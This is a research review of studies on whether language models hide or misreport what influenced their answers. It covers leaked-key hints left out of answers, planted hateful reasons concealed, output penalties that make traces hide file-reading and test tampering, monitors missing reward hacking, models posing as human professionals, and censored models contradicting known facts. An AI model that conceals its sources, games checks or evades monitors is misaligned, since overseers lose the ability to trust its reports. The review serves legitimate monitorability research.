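| Hint | Times followed | Mentioned only in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 652 | 72.2% |
| A leaked answer key gives this answer | 3,239 | 62.7% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,854 | 56.2% |
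| The question's metadata contains this answer | 1,538 | 55.4% |
| The option always comes first | 186 | 40.9% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,037 | 38.7% |

The first view predicts the difference between the leaked key and the professor. The difference is even larger when we count every answer that didn't mention the hint, whether or not the trace did. About 59% of the answers that followed the professor used hint-related words, compared with about 20% of those that followed the leaked key.

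The top row of the table is a problem for the first view. It is harmless for a model to repeat an answer it gave in an earlier conversation, yet only about 11% of the answers that followed this hint mentioned it. The first view could still fit this result if "sensitive" covered everything unflattering, since repeating an earlier answer looks lazy and graders might dislike that too. But with that definition, the view could explain almost any pattern of omissions, so these results would no longer support it.

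Young's word lists may also exaggerate how selective the models were, because they set a stricter standard for the leaked answer key than for the professor's opinion. An answer counted as disclosing the key only if it contained "unauthorized", "stolen", "leaked" or "confidential", so one that credited "the answer key" without saying how anyone had obtained it counted as not disclosing it. For the professor's opinion, the word "professor" was enough. The test could also miss an answer that referred to "our previous conversation", because the list for that hint included "previously" but not "previous".

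The hints also differed in how often the models followed them. Every model saw every question with each kind of hint, for 5,976 attempts in all. The models followed the leaked key in about 54% of these attempts, the professor in 34%, and their own supposed earlier answer in 11%. A weak hint may have mostly changed answers the models were unsure of, and the models might explain such answers differently.

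In Young's data, the three models that omitted the hint most often were Step-3.5-Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Combined, they mentioned it only in the trace in 95% of the cases where they followed the leaked key and 94% of those where they followed the professor. Models that omit this much usually answer with a single letter, which leaves out every source, as the brevity argument predicts. For the other nine models combined, the figures are 50% and 30%. The difference between the two hints therefore comes almost entirely from models that more often write answers in which a source could appear.

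One question asked what share of Americans consider free media very important, and the hint said the leaked answer key gave B. GPT-OSS-120B discussed the unauthorized access in its trace and then answered B. R1 told the user it had relied on "the given hint about unauthorized access to the answer key database". Both models were trained with reinforcement learning, so this training evidently doesn't always teach a model to hide such a source.

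Models sometimes write in the trace that they plan to omit something. In one trace, GPT-OSS-120B wrote that it would not state in its final reasoning that option D was false, "to avoid confusion". The model planned to omit a contradiction rather than the source of its answer.

The traces show little sign that models hide the leaked key. In *Lie to Me*, Young used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether each trace relied openly on the hint. By this measure, 79.4% of traces did so for the leaked key, the highest rate for any hint, compared with 53.9% for the professor and 35.5% for the supposed earlier answer. The other scoring method, which began with a word search, put the professor first at 97.3% and the leaked key at 88.4%. The ranking depends on the scoring method, but under both methods at least 79% of traces acknowledged the leaked key. Most of the omissions occur when a model acknowledges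 the hint in its trace but leaves it out of its answer.

### Reasons planted in the trace

Hao and colleagues came closer to holding the effect of the information constant. They planted a sentence in the trace telling a model to leave the most obvious name off a list, and gave either a plausible or an extreme reason. For Einstein, the plausible reason was that pseudoscientific groups had co-opted his name, and the extreme reason was that he was human and the model hated humans. They ran each of 50 lists 100 times with each kind of reason, on three open-weight models, and then asked the model why it hadn't mentioned the missing name. A reply counted as disclosure only if it gave the planted reason and presented it as the model's own.

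| Model | Name left out, extreme reason | Name left out, plausible reason | Extreme reason disclosed | Plausible reason disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.6% | 56.4% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 91.9% | 92.9% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.2% | 86.1% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

Qwen3-235B provides the best evidence for selective disclosure in these studies. The two reasons affected its lists almost equally, but it disclosed the plausible one about four times as often.

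According to the paper's description of its method, the researchers asked the follow-up question only when the name was missing, but according to its description of the results, they asked it after all 30,000 lists. If they asked it every time, R1 often had to explain the absence of a name that was on its list. Its disclosure rates for only the lists that left out the name could then be as high as 63% for plausible reasons and 7% for extreme ones, which would make the gap even wider.

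A more serious uncertainty is that the paper does not specify whether the models still had their earlier traces in context in every run when they answered the question. They did in the two full conversations that the paper reproduces. In one, R1 recalled that it had left Einstein out from resentment toward humanity, and wrote in its new trace, "But I can't reveal that irrational bias." Its visible reply talked about the period in which Einstein worked.

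Unless the experiment ruled out guessing, some of the apparent disclosures may be lucky guesses. A model asked why it left Coca-Cola off a list of famous drinks companies might well say that sugary drinks are unhealthy, which was the plausible reason planted for that list. It would be very unlikely to guess that it hated humans. Guessing would therefore raise the disclosure rate only for plausible reasons, creating a gap between the two kinds of reason even if the models concealed nothing.

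The two reproduced conversations also began with a system prompt telling R1 that its thinking was private and that users couldn't see it without its permission. That may have encouraged R1 to conceal its reason, so these conversations are weak evidence of what it would do under ordinary instructions.

Training against hateful language could explain why models avoid repeating the extreme reason, but a model can acknowledge such a reason without endorsing it. One reply that counted as disclosure told the user, without repeating the offensive wording, that the model's private thinking had contained "a highly unprofessional, emotionally charged instruction to avoid Einstein at all costs", and called it a critical error. The low disclosure rates for extreme reasons suggest that models seldom did this, as one would expect if training had taught them to avoid the whole subject.

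In a conversation with R1, Hao and colleagues also varied where they placed an extreme reason for leaving Abraham Lincoln off a list of presidents. When it was in the user's message, R1 wrote that Lincoln was missing "solely because you explicitly instructed me to avoid mentioning him". When it was in the system prompt or the trace, R1 made up historical criteria. R1 could evidently acknowledge the instruction when it could attribute it to the user. But this is a single case study, and R1 disclosed only an instruction that the user already knew about.

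The researchers compared Qwen3-8B's activations with patterns associated with flattery, malice and dishonesty to find out what happens inside a model when it gives a false explanation. The strongest correlation was 0.56, for flattery. The correlations were almost the same for extreme and plausible reasons, so they do not explain why the models disclosed one kind more often than the other.

### Why DeepSeek-R1 mentioned harmful hints and ignored helpful ones

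In *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Cornish and Rogers (2025) found what looks like the opposite of selective disclosure, since R1 acknowledged a hint far more often when it was harmful. They gave R1 445 logic puzzles about the order of several objects, such as birds on a branch. In one version, a line resembling a developer's note said the correct answer was A. R1's trace acknowledged the note in 283 of the 299 cases where it was wrong (94.6%), but in only 2 of the 146 where it was right (1.4%).

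The researchers used "harmful" to mean that the hint pointed to a wrong answer, not that it was improper. The hint had the same wording whether it was right or wrong, so it was equally sensitive either way. R1 showed the same pattern that Redwood Research found in all thirty of its models, and this pattern can arise without any tendency to hide sensitive information.

Cornish and Rogers's count also differs from those in most hint tests because it includes every puzzle, whether or not the note changed the answer. R1 solved all but one of the puzzles without a hint, so notes giving the right answer could change almost none of its answers. By the usual test, R1 didn't use most of these helpful notes, so not mentioning them doesn't count as an omission. When a note did change R1's answer from right to wrong, R1 acknowledged the note in its trace in 30 of 31 cases.

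The helpful notes still affected how carefully R1 worked, even when they left its answer unchanged. On puzzles whose answer was A, R1 rechecked its reasoning about 62% of the time without a note and 45% of the time with a helpful one. With a wrong note, it rechecked 99.7% of the time, presumably because its reasoning kept arriving at a different answer.

A comparison within the same data bears more directly on sensitivity. In another version of the puzzles, the user said they thought the answer was A and asked for the model's opinion. When this suggestion was wrong, R1 acknowledged it in its trace in 29.8% of cases, compared with 94.6% for the developer's note when the note was wrong. R1 therefore mentioned the more suspicious hint far more often, even though it described the note as hidden in nine cases. The two hints didn't have equal effects, though, because the user's suggestion hardly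 ever changed an answer.

### Silence in the text that users see

Much of the disagreement disappears when reasoning traces are considered separately from text addressed to the user. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned improper hints more often than hints in general, and R1's traces mentioned the developer's note more often than the user's opinion. The clearest exception is Anthropic's figure for R1, which Redwood Research could not reproduce. But in visible answers and replies to follow-up questions, models disclosed the leaked key less often than the professor's opinion, and the hateful reason less often than the plausible one.

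The first view can explain this if graders mostly score the visible text, because mentioning a leaked key would then be penalized mainly in that text. The by-product view can also explain part of it. An answer key is a good reason to believe an answer whether or not it was stolen, so a model that kept only what was relevant to the question might mention the key and leave out the theft. That would count as silence under Young's word list. The same model would have little reason to mention its own supposed earlier answer, the hint that models left out most.

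Young has published the models' outputs, so anyone could check how many of the answers counted as silent mention an answer key without saying that it was stolen. If most of them do, the models disclosed the source but not how improper it was. If the answers instead give a full explanation without mentioning any key, the first view becomes more plausible.

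## Does training on visible answers cause omissions in the reasoning?

To show that grading causes omissions, researchers have to train copies of one model with and without a penalty and compare them. Finding omissions in finished models isn't enough, because a model could have learned the pattern elsewhere, for instance from its first training texts.

If graders mark down answers that mention a source, the answers will probably stop mentioning it. The effect on the reasoning trace is less obvious. Developers often keep graders from seeing traces, as OpenAI did in deliberative alignment, partly so that the traces remain useful for monitoring. If penalizing the answer also changes the trace, hiding traces from graders isn't enough.

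### Penalties on the answer that changed the trace

Drori, Marks and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* and in a shorter research note before it. They trained small open-weight Qwen models by reinforcement learning, with

reward = score for the task − penalty for mentioning something in the answer.

The note's penalty never depended on the reasoning trace. In the first experiment, Qwen3-4B read about objects such as a shiny metal cube, some of which set off a detector, and had to work out whether a new object would set it off. The model lost reward for writing "detector" in its answer, and in some runs the word disappeared from the trace as well. The model could just have changed its vocabulary, since the puzzle can be solved without using the word.

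In the second experiment, the model had to find the size of the largest island in a grid and submit it through a computer terminal. The researchers had added a random number to the stored answer, so a correct count always failed. The model could succeed only by reading the stored answer in the file that checked submissions, or by changing that file. When the researchers penalised the phrase "ground truth" in the model's answers, the phrase almost disappeared from the reasoning traces, although the model was still reading a variable with that name. The penalty did not affect how often the model succeeded.

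The researchers then replaced the banned phrase with a judge, GPT-4.1-mini, which penalised any mention of reading the file. The judge saw only the model's short explanations of its commands, but the model mentioned reading the file less often in both the explanations and the traces. In most attempts, the model claimed that it couldn't read the file in the same turn that it read it. It did not do this in runs without the penalty. The penalty lowered the success rate by 11 percentage points, to 82.6%. In one run four times as long, the model succeeded 87% of the time, and the judge's measure of such mentions in the traces fell to 0.05.

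The later paper averaged ten runs in each of three settings. In the first, a version of the terminal task with Qwen3-8B, the traces again mentioned the file less often while the model nearly always submitted the right answer.

In the second, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model factored the derivatives of polynomials and lost reward when its answer included the expanded derivative. The expanded derivative disappeared from the trace too. The model can reach the answer without expanding, so this is not concealment. For example, the derivative of (x − 1)²(x + 2) expands to 3x² − 3, but the product rule gives 3(x − 1)(x + 1) without that step. The researchers accept that the penalty changed the reasoning itself in this setting.

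The third setting is the closest to a hint test. The researchers randomly assigned the correct answers to Qwen3-4B's questions, so the model could do well only by following a hint, such as a professor's opinion. A judge penalised answers that mentioned the hint. The model still followed the hint but mentioned it much less often in its reasoning trace than a copy trained without the penalty. The copies differed only in the penalty, so it caused the drop in mentions.

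### How a penalty reaches text that no grader reads

Drori and colleagues describe two ways that training on visible answers can cause omissions in the trace. The first arises because the model writes its answer after its trace, so the trace influences the answer. Suppose the answer mentions a hint 60% of the time when the trace does, and 10% of the time when it doesn't. If each mention in the answer is penalized by 1, the average penalty is 0.6 when the trace mentions the hint and 0.1 when it doesn't. The algorithm applies this penalty to the whole response, including the trace, so training makes traces that omit the hint more likely.

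The second route exists because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer. Training a model to avoid a subject in its answers can make it avoid that subject everywhere, including in its reasoning, much as someone who stops swearing at work may also swear less at home.

Both routes appear in the standard formula for the training update. For a question q, a trace c and an answer a with reward R, the algorithm moves the weights in the direction

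R × [∇ log P(c | q) + ∇ log P(a | q, c)],

averaged over many responses. Each ∇ term is the change in the weights that would most increase the probability of that text. The first term credits or blames the trace for the answer that followed it, which is the first route. The second term concerns only the answer, but it changes weights that the model also uses to write traces.

Each route has its own remedy. Reward targeting removes the penalty from the first term, so a trace is still rewarded when the model solves the task but is not penalized when the answer mentions something forbidden. The other remedy, called mind and face, uses one model to write the trace and another to write the answer.

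In the terminal task, the two remedies together removed the effect on the trace and kept the reward high. In the polynomial task, they restored most of the missing derivatives at the same reward. They worked badly in the hint setting. Either remedy alone kept the hint in the trace but lowered the reward, and using both brought the reward close to zero, a loss that a developer would be unlikely to accept.

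The first route should weaken as training goes on. Once the model never mentions the hint in its answers, whatever its trace contains, leaving the hint out of the trace no longer improves the score. A model that quickly learned to omit the hint from its answers might therefore still mention it in its traces. This would fit Young's finding that finished models acknowledged a leaked key far more often in their traces than in their answers. If their training penalized such mentions in answers, the penalty left most of the mentions in the traces.

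The effect was easy to produce. It appeared with both of the first two banned phrases the researchers tried, although they had to revise the judge's instructions several times before it penalised answers sensibly. Later work found that such omissions can carry over to tasks outside training. But the experiments used small models, and in the terminal and hint settings the model could find the answer without reasoning about where it came from. The experiments also didn't test selectivity. In the hint setting, for example, the researchers did not check whether the model still mentioned other sources that graders had never penalised it for mentioning.

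### Omissions that appear without a penalty

Traces can also become uninformative when no grader penalises disclosure. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained pairs of models from the same starting point. In each pair, one model's reward matched its instructions and the other's conflicted with them.

In one task, the prompt set a word limit, but only answers that exceeded it earned a reward. In another, the model scored two responses that people had liked equally, one from Google's Gemini and one from Claude, and earned a higher reward for favouring Gemini's. In the third, the model had to write code that passed some tests and failed others.

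On average, models trained with the conflicting reward did what that reward favoured 87% of the time, compared with 5% for the other models. A monitor, GPT-5.6 Luna, read the traces and flagged only 18% of these cases. In some cases, the trace discussed staying within the word limit, but the answer was three times that length.

The Gemini task most resembles a hint test, because the developer's name determined the scores. The traces rarely discussed this bias. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines hits and false alarms, the monitor scored 0.04 or lower on this task for all three models. This is good evidence for the by-product view, because a developer's name is hardly sensitive and mentioning it carried no penalty.

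Yan and Hewitt suggest that the models mainly discuss what is in the prompt, and the prompt doesn't describe the reward. To test a remedy, they had another model infer the reward from earlier training runs and write a description. They added this description to the prompt for half of the training responses, then trained the model to produce the same responses without the description. The monitor's detection rate rose from 18% to 85%, and one trace included the sentence "We need to produce buggy solution." The models had therefore been able to write about what they were doing. The remedy also caused more false alarms about correctly trained models, especially in the Gemini task.

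Jia and colleagues studied similar shortcuts. In one task, a small model did arithmetic with a professor's guess in the prompt that was right three times out of four. In another, models repaired code and could earn the reward by using a table of the expected outputs while describing a search for the bug in their reasoning traces. They found that ordinary training can raise the reward while leaving such shortcuts largely unmentioned. The shortcuts became more visible in the traces when they changed how training updated the weights, for example by stopping the answer from drawing directly on the prompt during the update. The reward stayed the same, so disclosure can depend on how a model is trained as well as on what is rewarded.

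The KL penalty, another setting of the algorithm, may matter too. It discourages a model from drifting far from its original behaviour. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, compared two training runs in which a model learned to cheat on coding tasks. The reasoning traces matched what the model did in the run without the penalty, but not in the run with it. The penalty could deter a model from writing open plans to cheat, which the original model might not have written. But two runs are too few to show that the penalty caused the difference.

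A fall in disclosure during reinforcement learning is therefore weak evidence that graders penalised disclosure. Drori and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing their penalised models with copies trained on the same task without the penalty.

### When graders saw the traces by accident

Two companies have reported mistakes that directly exposed reasoning traces to grading. Anthropic disclosed in its 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview that a technical error had given the reward code access to the traces in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes covered graphical computer use, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. The same error affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

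The damage depends on whether the traces changed the scores. A program that checks whether a spreadsheet contains the right total gives the same score whatever the model wrote in its trace. But in some cases the traces also reached preference models, which predict what human graders would prefer and could easily give a lower score to a trace that mentioned cheating.

Anthropic doesn't know whether the error significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning, but considers it plausible that the error had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets. In the SHADE-Arena test, models try to complete a hidden task without a monitor noticing. Among runs with long traces, the success rate rose from about 0% for previous models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. Other differences between the models could explain the rise.

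Anthropic also says that, early in its training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of earlier Claude models, which had learned from still earlier ones. The first models in this chain had some incentive to minimise harmful content in their traces. A model could therefore inherit a habit of leaving out sensitive material even if no grader had penalised that model's own traces.

OpenAI reported a similar mistake in May 2026, after building a system to search its training runs for such cases. Some of its graders, which were language models, had been able to read the reasoning traces of the models they scored. These graders scored 1.5% of the attempts in the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines the company's evidence.

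OpenAI first checked whether access to the reasoning trace had changed the graders' scores. Graders with access agreed with graders without it about as often as two groups without access agreed with each other when given slightly different instructions. OpenAI also measured how well a monitor could detect various kinds of behaviour from the traces. This monitorability score stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. The company reran training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the score, but it did not rerun training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

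OpenAI also ran experiments that deliberately put pressure on reasoning traces. All but one affected more samples than were affected in the training of any released model. The pressure was not enough to change the trace properties that OpenAI examined.

Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's conclusion that the mistake probably did little harm. The reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern he would have had without it. His main doubt was about effects too small for these checks to detect. If access to the trace changed only 1% of the affected scores, the comparison between graders could miss it. He guessed that the whole training run might have covered ten trillion tokens. If so, even 1% of the affected part would be 1.5 billion tokens.

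He was also concerned about subjects that rarely come up. Suppose a model mentioned a misaligned goal in one in a thousand of the affected attempts, and graders penalized it only in those attempts. The model might learn to stop mentioning such goals while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same, which would leave its monitorability score unchanged. He put the chance that something like this had happened at about 3%. A steady overall score is therefore weak evidence against selective disclosure, which would be this kind of change.

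Redwood Research also had to rely on OpenAI's word for several points, and OpenAI treats how much computing power it uses for reinforcement learning as a commercial secret. The review warns against overemphasizing such accidents, because penalties on answers and training on older models' outputs could plausibly do more damage.

### Models that play human experts

Some omissions depend on the instructions a model receives, and a single sentence can reverse them. Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, asked 16 open-weight models four questions about their knowledge, starting with how they had acquired it. The models acknowledged being AI systems in at least 99.8% of responses when they had no assigned role or the role of an AI assistant. When Diep told them they were human professionals, the average fell to 36.2%, with 60.1% for a financial adviser and 24.0% for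 a neurosurgeon. One model playing the neurosurgeon described medical school, a six-year residency and thousands of operations.

These accounts give a false source for the model's knowledge, much as a model can offer an argument about anatomy instead of disclosing that it used a leaked answer key. Diep then varied the neurosurgeon's instructions in a separate experiment.

| Instruction | Responses that acknowledged being an AI |
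|---|---|
| "You are a renowned neurosurgeon…" | 22.7% |
| "You are roleplaying as" the same neurosurgeon | 12.4% |
| Original role, plus "Always prioritize honesty" | 26.2% |
| Original role, plus "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" | 66.6% |

The figures come from a revised version of the study. Diep found that the judge had sometimes read two models' private reasoning as well as their answers, and collected those models' 1,600 responses again.

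Explicit permission nearly tripled disclosure without changing any model's weights. The models could evidently acknowledge being AI systems while playing the role, so the original omissions came largely from following an instruction to be someone else. Under neutral instructions, disclosure was almost 100%, which would be unlikely if training had penalized mentioning AI in general.

Training may still affect how a model weighs a role against honesty. The effect of permission ranged from −8 percentage points in one model to +89.5 in another, and the general request for honesty made little difference.

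Two comparisons in the study seem to point more directly to training. Across the four professional roles, DeepSeek-V3 disclosed being an AI in 74.2% of responses, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did so in 17.6%. The standard version of Qwen3-235B disclosed it in 73.0% of responses, and the reasoning version in 24.4%.

However, the models in each pair may differ in many ways besides safety training. Developers train reasoning models on different data and with different rewards, and a model that works through its instructions at length might play the role more thoroughly. Reasoning models also do not generally disclose less. OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models, which also reason before answering, disclosed being AI systems in 70.4% and 64.6% of responses. The study's five reasoning models averaged about 47%, compared with about 32% for the other eleven models.

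### Training with and without safety data

*Emergent Unfaithfulness* comes closer to isolating the effect of safety training. It trained the same base model, Llama-3.1-8B, with a published recipe, Tulu 3, once with all the data and once without the safety examples. It then asked the models to summarise documents, some of which made claims that conflicted with what models usually learn is true or acceptable. A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, even if it added a separate disclaimer.

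Leaving out the safety data made summaries of safety-related documents more faithful, by 2.2 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning. The improvement was 7.5 points after a further stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which the model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Summaries of documents with false facts or faulty mathematics became slightly less faithful. Safety data therefore made the model alter sensitive material specifically, as expected under the first view.

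The safety data accounts for only a small part of the gap in faithfulness. After DPO, the models trained on all the data were 21.8 points less faithful to documents they disagreed with than to documents they agreed with. Without the safety data, the gap was still 20.2 points. Removing that data also lowered the model's general capability score from 64.3 to 59.1, so the two versions differed in more than how they handled sensitive subjects.

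A second intervention had a larger effect. The researchers rebuilt the preference pairs to favour faithful summaries and repeated only the DPO stage, which reduced the gap from 21.6 to 10.7 points. Graders' preferences clearly matter, but the original preferences still favoured faithful summaries, though less strongly on safety-related topics. The Tulu 3 reward model, which predicts those preferences, scored the faithful version higher in 78.6% of safety-related pairs, compared with 97.4% of pairs on subjective topics.

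The study measured whether models reported a document correctly, not whether they disclosed what had influenced an answer. Drori and colleagues penalised disclosure, but in toy tasks with invented rules. No known study has trained the same base model under a realistic policy both with and without a penalty for mentioning restricted sources.

Suppose the policy protects patients' records. Graders would penalize both copies of the model for revealing private details in an answer, but they would penalize only one copy for saying that a record had influenced the answer. Researchers could then compare how often each copy disclosed using a record with how often it disclosed using a textbook, choosing records and textbooks that changed its answers equally often. If the second penalty reduced disclosure of the record much more than disclosure of the textbook, it would have made the model selective.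 If it reduced both equally, it would have made the model generally reluctant to name its sources.

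## What political restrictions do to models' accounts

Political censorship is the closest substitute for that experiment because it is a real policy whose forbidden topics researchers know in advance. Chinese companies train their models under such a policy, and several let anyone download the models and read their reasoning traces.

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes the Chinese government's 2023 rules, which prohibit content that incites subversion, undermines national unity or harms the nation's image. Companies must prevent illegal content both by screening it and by retraining their models, so a restriction can come from a model's weights, an outside filter, or both.

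### DeepSeek-R1's traces and answers

In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) compared what DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its reasoning trace with what it told the user. They took 646 topics from China Digital Times, a news organisation that archives articles censored in China. In early 2025 they asked R1, in Chinese, to comment on each topic as a social issue in China. They also asked it about 20 topics unrelated to China, such as global warming and the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal.

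They split each topic into words and calculated a relevance score:

relevance score = 100 × (topic words found in the answer ÷ topic words found in the trace)

Suppose, as an invented example, that the topic is "factory workers' strike" and all three words appear in the trace. An answer that mentions factory workers but not the strike scores 67, and an answer about the benefits of exercise scores 0.

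Twelve of the 646 prompts (1.9%) produced no answer. DeepSeek's service rejected four of them with the error message "Content Exists Risk" and returned blank replies to the other eight. For another 72 prompts (11.1%), the trace contained at least one of the topic's words but the answer contained none. Neither problem occurred with the neutral topics, which also generally had higher scores.

Most of the 72 answers concerned criticism of the government or its leaders, or calls for collective action. Prompts about particular events lost their topic words more often than prompts about general issues. The most affected subjects were courts and policing, politics, and history. None of the 37 prompts about technology, the environment or rural life were affected.

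To find out what else was missing, Qiu and colleagues gave each of R1's traces to DeepSeek-V3 and treated V3's reply as the answer R1 should have given. V3's replies often included words that R1's answers left out, such as "government", "policy", "data" and "transparency". In answers about particular events, R1 also used "media", "participation" and "oversight" less often.

On general issues, R1 used "innovation" more often than V3 did for 49 topics and less often for 17. It used "enhance" more often for 55 topics and less often for 23. Both words are among the 500 most common in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, and the researchers take R1's more frequent use of them as a sign of propaganda.

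### Problems with the comparison

Twenty neutral topics are too few to rule out chance. If R1 dropped every topic word from its answers to neutral prompts just as often as from the others, the probability of seeing no such case in 20 would be

(1 − 72/646)²⁰ ≈ 0.09.

The difference in scores is stronger evidence, since it was statistically significant for both events and general issues. But none of the neutral topics concerned China, so the difference might reflect how R1 treats Chinese subjects in general, including ones that aren't sensitive. Uncontroversial Chinese topics, such as a new railway line, would have made a better control.

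Counting words is also a crude way to measure meaning. An answer that discussed the strike at length but called it an industrial dispute could score 0. An answer would score 100 if it denied that any factory workers' strike had happened. An open refusal would also score 0, even though it doesn't mislead the user about whether something is missing. The 72 answers may include refusals and paraphrases as well as evasions.

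The comparison with V3 is weaker still. R1 writes both its trace and its answer, but Qiu and colleagues chose V3 because they understood R1 to pass its trace to the base model to write the answer. V3 received the trace as a new prompt, so it may sometimes have been assessing the trace instead of answering the question. The words most often missing from R1's answers, compared with V3's, included "review", "dimension" and "objective", which would suit a critique of someone's notes. Qiu and colleagues also count "influence" as suppressed in answers about events and as possible propaganda in answers about general issues.

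V3 may have left out some of the same material as R1. For *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 prompts that R1 censored but three American models did not flag as unsafe. V3 censored about 13% of them. Where V3 also censored its answer, comparing R1 with V3 would make R1 look more open than it was.

The count of 72 answers does not depend on V3, so it is the more reliable result. It suggests that R1's answers sometimes leave out a sensitive topic that appears in its trace, but the word lists give little evidence of why.

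### What Qwen3 knows and leaves out

Researchers need to show that a model had the information it left out before they can call the omission suppression. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) did this for two Qwen3 models from the Chinese company Alibaba in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*. They generated 960 questions on 12 topics, including the Tiananmen protests, Tibet and Covid, and tested the models on 90 of the questions that Qwen3-32B had answered least accurately.

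To list the facts that a good answer might contain, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model without these restrictions, answer each question 20 times. They kept the facts that appeared in at least three of its answers and that a Google model confirmed, over 1,500 in total. They then asked each model every question ten times.

| | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
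| Answers that refused | 6.4% | 17.6% | 0.0% |
| Average share of facts stated in an answer | 44.9% | 14.1% | 82.0% |
| Answers that contradicted at least one fact | 36.6% | 45.4% | 3.9% |
| Facts contradicted more often than stated, over ten answers | 22.2% | 43.8% | 0.8% |
| Facts neither stated nor contradicted in any of ten answers | 9.0% | 29.8% | 1.4% |

Refusals were the smallest part of the problem. Both Qwen3 models contradicted a known fact much more often than they refused to answer, and a user would have no sign that such an answer was wrong. GPT-4.1-mini's average answer also left out 18% of the facts, even though the list of facts came from its own answers, so some omissions result from keeping an answer short.

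The questions were chosen to be difficult for Qwen3, so these percentages don't show how often it misleads people about Chinese politics in general. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) later reused the 90 questions and found that larger models in the newer Qwen3.5 family produced fewer political falsehoods than smaller ones.

The best evidence that Qwen3 had the information is that it sometimes answered correctly. When asked about the Uyghurs, it usually produced falsehoods but occasionally stated the facts. Over ten answers, Qwen3-32B stated 69% of all the facts more often than it contradicted them, while a single answer stated 45% on average.

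Casademunt and colleagues got the models to state more facts by changing the context in which a question appeared, or by training them on examples of honesty unrelated to China. After this training, the share of facts that Qwen3-VL-8B mostly got right over ten answers rose from 26% to 73%. The examples contained none of the missing facts, so the model must already have learned them. Instructing Qwen3-32B to be completely honest had much less effect. The model stated more facts, but 35% of its answers still contradicted at least one fact.

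### Can a censored model recognise its own false answers?

Casademunt and colleagues also had the models judge their earlier answers. In one version, they presented the answer as another model's work. In the other, they asked the model whether its last response contained anything inaccurate or biased.

| | False answers flagged | Truthful answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, answer presented as another model's | 80.9% | 8.3% |
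| Qwen3-32B, asked about its own answer | 77.6% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, answer presented as another model's | 95.5% | 29.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, asked about its own answer | 20.5% | 51.6% |

When their own answers seemed to come from another model, Qwen3-32B recognised falsehoods with 86% balanced accuracy and Qwen3-VL-8B with 83%. GPT-4.1-mini, judging the same answers, reached 92% and 96%. The censored models were therefore fairly good at recognising their own falsehoods, although the researchers had made the task easier by removing answers that were hard to classify.

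When asked about its own answers, Qwen3-VL-8B had a balanced accuracy of 34%, below the 50% expected by chance. It correctly identified a fifth of its false answers as false, but also labelled half of its truthful ones as false. Direct questions were therefore a poor way to find out what this model could recognise under another description. The same restriction may have affected the follow-up reply, so that the model treated the official position as accurate.

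### Missing facts and missing sources

These studies show that models can leave out or contradict facts they have learned, but they didn't test whether models hide where their information came from, because the researchers didn't give the models any sources to credit. No known study has tried giving R1 two articles with the same casualty figure, one from the *People's Daily* and one from a banned website. If each article changed R1's answer equally often but R1 credited the newspaper more often, that would be selective disclosure.

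A model can also misreport the restriction's role in its answer. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) give the example of a question about Tiananmen Square. The trace reads "I remember that I should not discuss sensitive topics", but the answer given to the user is that the model is "not sure how to approach this type of question yet", which presents a rule as a lack of ability. This is a single illustration, and the researchers did not measure how often models give false reasons for refusing.

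### Restrictions in the weights and outside them

Researchers can rule out an outside filter by running a downloaded model on their own computers. Naseh and colleagues report that R1's censorship persists when people run the model this way, so at least part of the censorship is in the weights.

They also found that when R1 censored an answer, its trace was empty. About 97% of the censored answers were stock statements favourable to China, and the rest were refusals. This seriously limits Qiu and colleagues' method, because an empty trace leaves nothing to compare with the answer.

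Rager and colleagues found the same pattern in DeepSeek-R1-70B, a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek trained on R1's output. In a sample with equal numbers of refusals and other answers, the trace ended immediately in 96% of the refusals. It also ended immediately in some short, harmless answers and in some longer ones that followed the official line. When the researchers forced an empty trace for 100 harmless questions, the model refused only three, so the empty trace seems to accompany censorship more than it causes it. Naseh and colleagues found hardly any censorship in this model with their own prompts, so the results depend heavily on how researchers choose and phrase the questions.

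Naseh and colleagues also showed that a little training can produce such behaviour. They trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples and 30 censored answers about Taiwan. The model then censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its mathematics and science scores barely fell. It also censored some other Chinese topics and sometimes answered ordinary science questions without writing a reasoning trace. Training a model to censor one subject can therefore make it less open about its reasoning on others.

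Filters outside the model leave different signs. The four error messages that Qiu and colleagues received almost certainly came from DeepSeek's service, not from R1. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reproduces another likely case, from an AI agent summarising the research by Rager and colleagues. The agent's text broke off mid-sentence, a line in Chinese suggested changing the topic, and the log recorded an unknown error.

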